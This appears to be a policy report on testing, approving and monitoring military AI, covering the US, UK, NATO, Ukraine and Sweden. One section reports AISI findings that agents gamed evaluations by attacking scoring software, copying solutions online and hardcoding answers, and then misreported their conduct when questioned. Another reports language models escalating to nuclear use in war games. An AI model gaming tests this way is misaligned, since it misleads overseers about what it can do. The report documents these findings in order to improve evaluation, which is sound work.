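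A shared harness would give the Pentagon test results that do not come from the vendor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to replace vendor-led and ad hoc evaluations with its own. At present, the same company can both sell systems and help test them. Scale AI is building Thunderforge, a generative AI system for operational and strategic planning at the Pentagon, under a contract that also covers the company's testing services, according to Executive Gov (2025). Scale AI staff also helped write the nuclear benchmark, and in May 2026 the company won a $500 million Pentagon contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

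Expert judgement is the main delay, and automation will not remove it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that such testing usually takes much longer than the timescales of the Pentagon's contracts with four developers of leading models (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). A harness could run a new model through thousands of tasks in a day, but officers could still need weeks to grade the results.

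### Language models in simulated crises

Staff may ask a model what to do as well as what is happening. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The country being advised had a larger effect than the added sentences. The average share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Part of that gap may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

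A model could be consistent without being cautious. Gemini varied least between runs and recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. DeepSeek's nuclear answers were largely a result of instability, since 78% of them came from prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in other runs. Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

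The study did not compare models with people, so it cannot show that models are more warlike than officers. The fixed options also leave out much of what an adviser would do, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of crisis prompts, models chose it 19% of the time.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

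GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have called it restrained. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference, but the result is a good reason to include time pressure in any test of a planning model.

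The percentages are less reliable than they look. Each pair of models played about one game per scenario, so Payne could not measure how much the results would vary between repeats, and Jensen's results suggest that they might vary a lot. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. To represent accidents, another rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. This happened at least once in 86% of games, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks came from this rule, and only Gemini's was deliberate. A critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a misleading headline that these numbers would support.

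League and Dawson (2026) describe a calmer game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute under AI control and expected escalation. There were nuclear demonstrations, but the players avoided war over several turns. The researchers then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows whether escalation in such games comes from the model, the rules or the story in the prompt.

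The worry about escalation dates from earlier models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation. The 2026 studies lack a human comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but with significant differences.

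One objection is that Payne's games don't test how a model advises a commander. In the games the model has to act and nobody can overrule it, whereas in a headquarters it drafts options that officers can change or throw away. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne accepts that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but replies that models already shape what human strategists discuss. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* supports using such simulations, arguing that leaders who refuse AI as an analytic tool would have to rely on narrower evidence and smaller samples.

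The objection rules out reading the 95% figure as a forecast, but the experiments are still useful because they identify conditions, such as deadlines and dramatic wording, that a test of a real planning tool should include. Neither Jensen nor Payne measured whether the advice changes decisions. A force could measure this by giving a model's options to a randomly chosen half of its staff teams and comparing the plans that the two groups send to their commander.

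### Agents that cheat on tests

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching files, running programs and using the results. These abilities also give it ways to earn a high score without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models have attacked the test software to find the scoring function, searched online for existing solutions and written known answers directly into their programs. AISI calls this cheating, without necessarily implying that the models intended to deceive.

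In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried forbidden shortcuts. Asking the models about their behaviour afterwards is a poor check, because they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

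AISI did not test military tasks, and agents may cheat more or less often in staff work. When an agent cheats, its test score is only an upper limit on the ability it has shown. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on 50 of those 80, only 30 passes are evidence of ability. In a planning test, an agent told to confirm each claim with two independent reports might cite two copies of the same report, and an automatic scorer that counts citations would pass it. A commander given that plan would see two citations for a claim that had only one source.

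Testers can keep the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach and record every step it takes. They can also leave a shortcut in some tasks to measure how often the agent uses it. AISI manually reviews runs from the capability evaluations it publishes. Military testers should do the same and include the runs with the best scores, which nobody would otherwise think to check.

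## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing systems

Testing gives an armed force figures, such as a detector's 4% miss rate or a language model's six bad summaries in a hundred. Someone then has to decide whether a unit may use a system with those figures, for which tasks and for how long.

Engineers and testers can support that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Car and medical-device manufacturers already rely on assurance cases, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). Whoever writes the case must explain how each test result supports a claim, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

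*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim specify the versions of the system and its model, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and what counts as acceptable risk. No evidence could refute a claim like "The detector is reliable", because it specifies none of these.

### An assurance case for a surveillance detector

Suppose an army wants to watch the roads to its ammunition depots using fixed cameras and a machine-learning detector. The main claim about the detector, with invented figures, is that version 3.2 alerts a guard to at least 90% of approaching vehicles, by day and night, except in fog or heavy snow. The guard decides what to do, and the detector does not control any barriers or weapons.

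| Supporting claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough vehicles | Testers drove past the cameras 400 times over 40 days, and it found 384 | All the drives were at one depot, in army trucks |
| A guard notices vehicles that it misses | In a two-week trial, guards watching the same video noticed 80% of vehicles | After months of good alerts, guards may stop watching |
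| It warns the guard about fog and heavy snow | It gave a warning in 49 of 50 recordings | Nobody recorded smoke or an iced-up lens |
| The depots run the version that testers tried | Technicians check a digital fingerprint of the software | The fingerprint does not reveal that somebody has moved a camera |

The measured detection rate was 96%. If results on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 drives count as about 143 independent ones, which still support a rate of about 92%. That figure applies only to army trucks at one depot, and an intruder may use another kind of vehicle, such as a white van, at a different depot.

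The second claim has a worse problem because the detector and the guards may miss the same vehicles, for instance if both struggle with unlit vehicles at night. A supplier might multiply the detector's 4% miss rate by the guards' 20% and conclude that only 0.8% of vehicles get past both, but that is correct only if the two fail independently. If their misses overlap, the true figure could be as high as 4%.

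People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and they may look for evidence that it is safe rather than for dangers. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case was based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that it missed serious hazards. One remedy is to have an independent reviewer write the strongest case against fielding the system.

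Reviewers can also disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on a research project's workshops, identifies the lack of objective criteria for judging a case as a difficulty. It also notes that suppliers may want to hide the inner part of their argument to protect trade secrets. The army could accept such secrecy about the fog warning, which it can test on its own recordings, but not about the origin of the training data, which it cannot check from outside.

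### Accepting the remaining risk

Even a sound case leaves some risk. At the depots, the detector will miss a few vehicles in every hundred, and nobody knows how well it detects vans. A named person should accept this risk in writing, because otherwise each office can assume that another has accepted it. That person needs the authority to refuse and the budget for an alternative, such as extra patrols. A project manager whose schedule depends on approval is a poor choice.

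The approval should list the version, the sites, the permitted conditions, the known weaknesses, an end date and the grounds for suspending the system. For example, testers might make 60 surprise drives a month, with the army suspending the detector if it misses 12 or more. A detector that still finds 90% of vehicles has only about a 1.5% chance of failing this check in a given month, while one that has fallen to 75% has about an 85% chance. The army should set such a rule before fielding the system, because commanders who depend on it will argue for keeping it.

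### The British directive, JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out detailed rules for these decisions. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, appears to be still in force. The ministry does not seem to have published a newer version, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) treats JSP 936 as the current directive. A review is now due, because the ministry promised one at least every two years.

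The directive applies to target recognition and planning tools as well as to language models in personnel work, but not to low-risk office software. A project team first rates the ethical risk by combining likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
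| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

Uses in weapons and other "novel and contentious" uses get special attention from the ministry's AI policy unit.

The team bases its rating on the residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. If the depot team assumes that guards catch most of the vehicles the detector misses, it may rate the detector's risk as moderate and keep the decision within the Army. But if the guards have stopped watching, the team has underestimated the risk and sent the decision to someone too junior. Teams should therefore have evidence that a safeguard works before they use it to lower a rating.

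Several people share responsibility:

- A responsible AI senior officer in each main organisation makes sure that it has suitable processes and clearly assigned duties.
- Risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life.
- Large or ethically risky projects should have an ethics manager and an independent check.
- The board of each organisation sends the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit.

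When a system moves from development into use, the senior officer of the receiving organisation must "understand and accept the risk". But the ministry explains in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that these officers do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. An officer could therefore rely on technical work they neither did nor oversaw when accepting a risk. This can work if a risk owner with technical advice has signed first, but the directive leaves the details to each organisation.

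The ministry requires tests across the approved operating conditions, at their boundaries and in realistic edge cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. A separate verification team uses data that the developers did not train on. If the system replaces a person or an older machine, the team must consider the performance targets that person or machine had to meet. For the depots, the team would need to find out how many vehicles guards noticed without the detector.

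The directive, JSP 936, sets no minimum detection rate or confidence level for any risk rating. CSIS wants the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub, to publish minimum standards of assurance for each rating. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where the directive is hard to apply, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The second part of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, might answer some of these questions, but *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's science laboratory, describes it as unavailable to the public.

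The ministry calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. In October 2025, when 17 organisations had appointed senior officers, the ministry said implementation of the directive was at a "formative stage".

The rule on stopping a system is firmer. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, staff must halt the system safely until they can manage the risk. They must also take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The rule works only if somebody has defined those bounds, such as the depots' limit of 12 missed vehicles.

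These checks now have to fit a faster schedule. Since April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence has sent AI purchases through a three-month route, according to CSIS, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter from the ministry's leaders, asks staff to "be bold" and promises to explore tools with the AI Security Institute that could "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tools could speed up testing, but somebody would still have to decide how many missed vehicles a depot can tolerate.

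### What NATO requires of its members

NATO's AI strategy also contains principles under which systems are expected to undergo testing and assurance throughout their life cycle, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles contain no risk levels and do not specify who approves a system. They are a political commitment by the member states, not a treaty, so a member that fielded a badly tested detector would break that commitment but would not, for that reason alone, violate international law.

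A certification standard was supposed to make the principles more concrete. In February 2023, NATO announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board had started work on one and would finish by the end of the year (NATO, 2023). In November 2024, the British directive still described the standard as under development.

Even a finished standard would bind few of the people who field weapons. According to the *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board*, NATO's own bodies will have to comply "once issued", while member states "may choose" to use the board's toolkits. Members can make such a standard binding through national rules or supplier contracts. JSP 936 is similarly binding within the British defence ministry, where staff must carry out every item marked "must", but suppliers have to follow it only as far as their contracts require.

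### Watching a system in service

JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's surroundings and its performance at an "appropriate rate". CSIS points out that the ministry has not yet turned this requirement into specific contract terms. Without them, a supplier may have no duty to deliver logs or to retrain a model whose performance is declining.

For each alert, the depots should store the image, the software version, the confidence score and what the guard did. The army also needs to keep a random sample of the video that produced no alerts and have people check it for vehicles the system missed.

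**Drift checks.** Staff usually don't know straight away which alerts were right, but they can quickly see whether the scores have changed. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts scores into bands and compares the share now in each band, *a*, with the share during testing, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose that 70% of the scores in testing were low, 20% medium and 10% high, and that in a snowy week the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%. The index is then about 0.13. Engineers often look more closely at anything above 0.1. But the index could rise because fewer vehicles came or because the detector stopped detecting them, and engineers can find out which only through checks such as the surprise drives.

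**Incident reports.** Guards should report near misses as well as harm, with the time and software version so that engineers can find the log. These reports can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but they are a bad way to estimate error rates because guards cannot report a vehicle that nobody noticed and may stop reporting if they expect blame. For systems bought from outside, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon checklist, includes checks on whether buyer and supplier have agreed who is accountable when something goes wrong and whether they have budgeted for monitoring and retraining.

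**Rollback.** If an update fails, technicians should be able to restore the previous version within minutes, and they should practise this. Restoring it will not help if the surroundings have changed or an enemy has found a disguise that defeats both versions. The unit then needs a method that does not depend on the detector, such as night patrols. A depot that has dismissed its patrols cannot easily suspend the system, whatever the terms of its approval.

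To withdraw a system permanently, the army has to remove the software from every site, keep the logs for later investigations and retrain people in the older method. If the approval has an end date, someone has to justify keeping the system. Otherwise, an ageing detector can stay in use because nobody has decided to remove it.

### Which updates need new tests or approval

The British ministry requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update. Retraining a detector on data from snowy conditions can make it perform worse in summer, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. Staff must also show again that the system performs well after any substantive change to the hardware or software it runs on, such as a new processor or operating system.

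Requiring full approval after every update would discourage useful repairs. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same conditions, and the full process for material changes, such as a new model design or a new environment. Contracts would state in advance what prompts a decision to retrain and who makes it. Applied to the depots, the division might look like this:

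| Change | Tests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new images from the same sites | All the old tests, plus new ones for the problem that prompted the retraining | Covered by the existing approval if the detector passes |
| New cameras or processors | Repeat trials on the new equipment | The risk owner confirms the existing approval |
| Use at a depot in the mountains | Local trials in several kinds of weather | New approval for that site |
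| Alerts that close a barrier automatically | Trials of the whole system, including harm from false alerts | New risk rating and new approval |

Routine updates can add up to a material change. If each version is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 96% to 86% without any update failing its test. Testers should therefore compare every new version with the one the risk owner originally approved.

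Monitoring is harder for agents built on language models. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that agents challenge several assumptions behind ordinary testing, including that evidence stays current and that a system's connections to other software are fixed. If another office changes a database that a planning agent searches, the agent may behave differently even though nobody has changed the agent or its model. The people who approve an agent therefore need to know about changes to the systems it connects to.

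### Ten Pentagon projects under review

The United States has guidance for much of this process. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising evidence for the Pentagon's systems around explicit claims and keeping it up to date after fielding. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) concludes that the core rules for buying software contain little on how to accept AI whose performance varies, but that supplementary guidance on testing covers this. A project that follows only the core rules could therefore lack a suitable standard for acceptance.

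Practice is less orderly, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026). The Pentagon bases its approach to "responsible AI" on six tenets from a May 2021 memorandum by the deputy secretary of defense. A central office for digital technology and AI provides guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out with their own staff and money. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI.

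GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Three involved weapons for countering camouflage or recognising targets (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Respondents for four projects said that no requirements matched the tenets, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

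The ten projects were selected from hundreds, so they cannot show how common these gaps are. The four without matching requirements did not necessarily break a binding rule, since the tenets are broad aims. Other rules still apply to those four, including the directive on autonomous weapons where relevant. A project at an early stage can still add requirements.

The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying. Monitoring needs logs, data access and funding, which a project team can arrange far more cheaply before signing a contract than after units receive the system. If the people in charge do not know whether monitoring will happen, they have probably not yet budgeted for it.

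GAO also found that the central office had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define the roles and meeting frequency of the forum where officials resolve problems with responsible AI. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar issues.

Two other changes may have weakened oversight. Until August 2025 the head of the central office reported to the deputy secretary of defense. The office now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, so the same official is responsible for developing new technology quickly and for overseeing its responsible use. In January 2026 Hegseth's strategy, which put speed first, expanded "responsible AI" to include using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. This addition has little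 to do with whether a model works.

### Fielding within weeks in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine leaves much less time for approval. Both sides change their drones, radio frequencies and jammers within weeks, so a guidance program that spent six months in trials could be obsolete before it reached any unit. British defence leaders cite Ukraine's experience as a reason to adopt AI faster. A commander in Ukraine may reasonably accept a drone that fails often if the alternative is to send soldiers.

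Combat can replace part of the testing programme. It exposes a system to real jamming, real camouflage and exhausted crews, which a test range can only imitate. It also reveals common faults quickly, but not rare ones. If units fly 200 drones a week with a new software version, a fault that ruins one flight in 50 has a 98% chance of appearing in the first week, while a fault that occurs once in 2,000 flights has only a 10% chance. If the developers replace the version after two weeks, they will probably never see the rarer fault, which is dangerous if it makes the drone turn back towards its own crew.

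Combat records also leave out many failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of the 200 drones keep their video link to the end and 56 of those hit their targets. The other 120 lose the link, and 36 of them hit. The success rate is 70% among the drones with complete video but 46% among all 200. Jamming both breaks the link and makes the drone more likely to miss, so misses are less likely than hits to be recorded. Ukraine has given units points for hits confirmed on video, which they can exchange for equipment. This gives units more reason to record hits than to document misses or strikes on the wrong vehicle.

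Success in the field is also hard to attribute. A new version may do well because the best crews received it first or because the enemy's jammers were elsewhere. Developers could randomly assign the old and new versions to comparable crews for a few days. This would cost little, since both versions run on the same drones, and developers would learn more from it than from a month of favourable reports.

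Combat feedback cannot replace checks that must come before the first strike, because crews may never learn whom they hit. Lawyers also ask whether a commander could foresee what the weapon would attack, and hit counts do not show this.

A force at war can shorten these checks without dropping them. Engineers could run a fixed set of tests overnight, including images of ambulances and friendly vehicles, and confirm that the drone will not endanger the crew that launches it. A named officer could then approve the new version for one sector and two weeks, with the previous version ready to restore. The software will probably change again by then, so the short approval adds little work for the unit, and each renewal requires someone to review what went wrong.

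## How Sweden chooses and approves learned systems

Sweden wants to field learned systems with some of Ukraine's speed while it is still at peace. Several agencies share the work. The Armed Forces (Försvarsmakten) decide what they need and use the equipment. The Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) buys it and runs many of the technical trials. The Defence Research Agency (FOI) and the Swedish Defence University do research. The government sets the direction and provides the money.

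The Armed Forces ordered a three-year research programme on unmanned boats, and FMV bought a small one, called Ran, as a demonstrator. In trials south of Stockholm, FMV tested the boat's software, range, manoeuvring and emergency stop, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden tests new unmanned boat in Baltic trials*. The purpose is to study how the navy could use such boats, so Ran does not need approval for service yet.

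FMV is thus both buyer and tester. The Armed Forces can act as a check, since they are a separate agency and their units have to use what FMV buys. That check is weaker in Sweden's fastest projects, where the agencies develop a system together.

### The Armed Forces' plan for 2025–2035

The Swedish Armed Forces (Försvarsmakten) set out their priorities in *Riktlinjer och plan 2025–2035*, dated 20 December 2024. They see AI mainly as a way to handle information faster than an opponent can. For joint targeting, in which several services and allies choose and strike targets together, they want automated information handling and shared decision-support systems.

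The navy plans to buy autonomous and remotely operated underwater vehicles for clearing mines, and the army wants remotely operated drones for reconnaissance and for directing fire. The special forces will use more autonomous unmanned systems and, later in the period, begin introducing decision-support tools. The plan does not sort these uses by risk, although misidentifying a building during targeting may get people killed, which is a more serious error than spending an hour on a rock mistaken for a mine.

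The Armed Forces call good data vital for AI, because models learn from whatever data are available, and they admit that the basic data in a number of their older systems need review. They also require recorded stocks of equipment to be correct and up to date. Suppose FMV buys a model that predicts which spare parts a brigade will need. If storekeepers have booked parts to the wrong units for years, the model will learn their mistakes. Test data from the same records will contain them too, so the model could score well and parts could still go to the wrong units. The plan does not set a measure of data quality or name anyone who decides when data are good enough.

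The Armed Forces also want better conditions for experiments, tests and validation. They intend to link combat schools, centres, and gaming and test facilities in a network of "BattleLabs", so that experts in different fields can share what they learn. A joint test environment will serve multi-domain operations, which coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Alongside their long-term work, they are to set up a faster track, called accelerated capability development, and adapt their research to support it.

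The schedule for joint targeting is less reassuring. Försvarsmakten wants an initial capability and at least one experiment by 2030, and it will try out and validate the capability only after that. Units could therefore have targeting tools in some form before anyone has validated the whole chain from sensor to strike. The plan allows for more than one experiment, but a single one would provide little evidence of how a learned component in that chain behaves in different seasons or under jamming.

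Buyers have to keep the time from need to delivery as short as possible, try alternative ways of purchasing, and minimise special national requirements. For a learned system, a national requirement may matter most, even if minimising such requirements makes sense for a truck or a radio. The army expects to fight mainly in subarctic and urban surroundings, and common detectors did badly on the drone footage from snowy northern Sweden. If FMV bought a foreign detector and dropped the winter test to save time, it could end up with one that hardly works for several months of the year. The Armed Forces ask that the risks taken in setting requirements be made clear, so someone should at least have to record that the winter test is missing.

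The research programme, carried out mainly by FOI, FMV and the Defence University, will put more effort into AI and autonomous systems. It will also strengthen research on how people and systems interact. The Armed Forces consider this one of the fields Sweden must research itself because it cannot buy the knowledge or find it in open sources.

### Which rules apply

Learned systems fall under the same general rules as other equipment, and the ten-year plan contains no rules specific to testing or approving them. Under the Armed Forces' system-safety handbook, H SystSäk, the supplier assesses the hazards, FMV issues a safety statement, and the Armed Forces decide whether to use the system. Another handbook, H ProgSäk, covers software in safety-critical applications. Military aircraft must also meet airworthiness rules called RML.

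Hazard analysis can only partly assess a learned system. Engineers can list the ways a drone might hurt someone, such as falling on a road or flying into a helicopter, and judge how severe each would be. They also need to know how likely each one is, but a general duty to assess risk does not specify how many test flights to make or what data to hold back for testing.

A NATO standard could fill part of this gap. Once Sweden has ratified a NATO standard and decided to implement it, the Armed Forces treat it as one of their own governing documents. NATO's review board began work on a certification standard for AI in 2023. If NATO finishes it and Sweden adopts it, it could become binding on Swedish units without a separate Swedish text.

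### The weapons-review delegation

Sweden has reviewed the legality of new weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. The Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects conducts these reviews. Government agencies report their projects to study, develop, buy or modify weapons or methods of combat, and the delegation examines them (Government Offices of Sweden, *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects*). If it finds a legal problem, it can urge the agency to change the weapon's design, restrict how units use it or consider another weapon.

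The delegation's mandate includes studies, so it can review a weapon that uses machine learning while engineers can still change it cheaply. The mandate also includes modifications, so a project to fit a reconnaissance drone with a bomb clearly falls within it, even though the unarmed drone might not count as a weapon.

A small country may struggle to produce the test results that a review of this kind needs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) warned that reviewing weapons with autonomous features takes complex procedures to test their performance and evaluate the risk that people lose control of them. Because these procedures require a great deal of money and expertise, SIPRI recommended that states cooperate and share information. Sweden, Norway and Finland would be natural partners because their forces would use many of the same weapons in the same snowy,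 forested terrain.

The best-known Swedish reports on autonomous weapons come from another body, the government's delegation on international law and disarmament (Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen). In an early report, the delegation observed that nobody seemed to have developed or fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that the debate had become unfocused because its central term was vague. A working group appointed in November 2020 followed up with the delegation's *Rapport med förslag om svenskt agerande vad gäller Dödliga autonoma vapensystem (LAWS)* (2021). Both reports concern Sweden's position in treaty talks, not the approval of any particular weapon.

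### A drone swarm in twelve months

In January 2025, Defence Minister Pål Jonson, army chief Jonny Lindfors and Saab chief executive Micael Johansson presented software that lets one soldier control up to 100 drones. The Armed Forces, FMV and FOI had developed it with Saab and the defence ministry, as the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector (2025) reported.

Sweden needed to be able to face an enemy with larger forces. Jonson argued that Sweden must make up for smaller numbers with better quality, and Lindfors argued that a stockpile of 100,000 conventional drones would become obsolete too quickly. The project took 12 months instead of the usual four to five years, partly because the minister and the army chief were personally involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech allows one operator to control*, which relays a report in the Swedish newspaper Expressen.

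A soldier gives the swarm a task, such as reconnaissance, positioning or identification, and the drones carry it out on their own. The software runs on drones that anyone can buy, and the drones can fly home to recharge. Saab says operators need only a few days of training.

A few days may be enough to learn the controls, but the operator also has to judge what the drones report. If each of 100 drones reports one possible vehicle every ten minutes, the operator receives ten reports a minute and has six seconds for each, with no time left to direct the swarm. The software would have to filter the reports, and a test would need to count the ones it removes.

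There is little public evidence of how well the swarm performs. The video that accompanied the announcement showed ten quadcopters over a snowy forest, according to C4ISRNET's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025). Ten drones are a poor guide to how a hundred will behave, because the number of pairs that could collide or disturb each other's signals rises from 45 to 4,950.

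heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* reports that the swarm's readiness in real conditions still needed to be verified at the time, and that the army was planned to receive it before the end of the year. I 13, an infantry regiment in Falun, was to be the first unit to get it. In March 2025 the army showed the swarm publicly for the first time at Arctic Strike, an experimental exercise in Älvdalen. Nordic Defence Sector's *Arctic Strike 25* (2025) describes the demonstration and its participants but gives no figures for vehicles found, false alarms or drones lost.

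Some trials continued after the exercise. FMV runs Demo Ucav, a wider project on unmanned systems that began in 2023 and involves hundreds of people from FMV, the Armed Forces and FOI. In April 2025 FMV reported that trials were under way at several units, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Trials underway in Sweden for joint UAS/C-UAS military project* (2025).

Before approving the swarm for reconnaissance, the Armed Forces would need to know how it performs with close to 100 drones in the air, operated by ordinary soldiers from Falun. They would also need detection rates for summer and winter, and a record of what the drones do when they lose contact with the operator. Jamming trials could check the developers' claim that the swarm is protected against electronic warfare.

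Jonson acknowledged that moving quickly meant "we will need to take some risks", a remark that High North News' *Sweden to test new drone swarm technology, says MoD Pål Jonson* took from Reuters. A government can reasonably risk money on a project that may fail, but risking soldiers' lives on a reconnaissance system that fails to detect vehicles in a forest is harder to justify. The project's structure makes these two risks more difficult to separate, because the agencies that built the swarm would also have to say if it wasn't ready, and the minister and the army chief had publicly backed it.

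Expressen also raised the possibility of a later version of the swarm that carries bombs, which a soldier or conscript without pilot training could order to attack. The same detector would then find targets instead of informing a patrol. Reconnaissance trials would not show whether the detector is good enough for that, and the weapons-review delegation would have to examine it.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

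The second project, Beyond, put a learned agent called Centaur in the Gripen E, Sweden's newest fighter. Centaur comes from the German company Helsing, and Saab, which builds the Gripen E, installed it under a contract from FMV. Beyond is part of a programme of concept studies for Sweden's next fighter system. The Armed Forces have recommended that Sweden choose by 2030 how to obtain combat aircraft after the Gripen, and demonstrators like this one are meant to inform that choice.

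Jennings (2025), in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, explains that Saab's more immediate aim is to reduce pilots' workload with software that it can update in days or weeks instead of months or years. Centaur is meant for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from many kilometres away. The flying is less violent than in the American dogfight tests, but the agent has to use incomplete information to decide when to approach, turn away or shoot.

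Before Centaur flew, Helsing and Saab spent about six months training and testing it, at first on data from Gripen simulators. Antoine Bordes of Helsing estimated that in a few hours the agent had gathered the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's flying experience. Centaur then made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025.

On the third flight, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes switched off the data the aircraft normally receives from command and control, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). Centaur tracked its opponent with sensor data, which made this part of the task harder than in the American flights of 2023, where the agents received the other aircraft's position directly.

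Published accounts differ on the pilot's role in the Gripen E flights with Centaur, Helsing's AI agent. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* describes a Gripen that handed control to Centaur, with a safety pilot aboard who could take it back. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) describes a pilot following Centaur's commands, and adds that the first two flights used a simulator. The simulated part was probably the opponent, since the Gripen E took off on 28 May with the agent aboard.

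The accounts are consistent if Centaur steered the aircraft and signaled when the pilot should fire, as Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* describes. Whether the pilot or Centaur decides to fire matters for approval. If the pilot decides whether to follow a cue to fire, Centaur is a decision-support system, and testers should measure how often pilots reject a bad cue. If Centaur itself chose the target and released the missile, the Gripen would become an autonomous weapon system.

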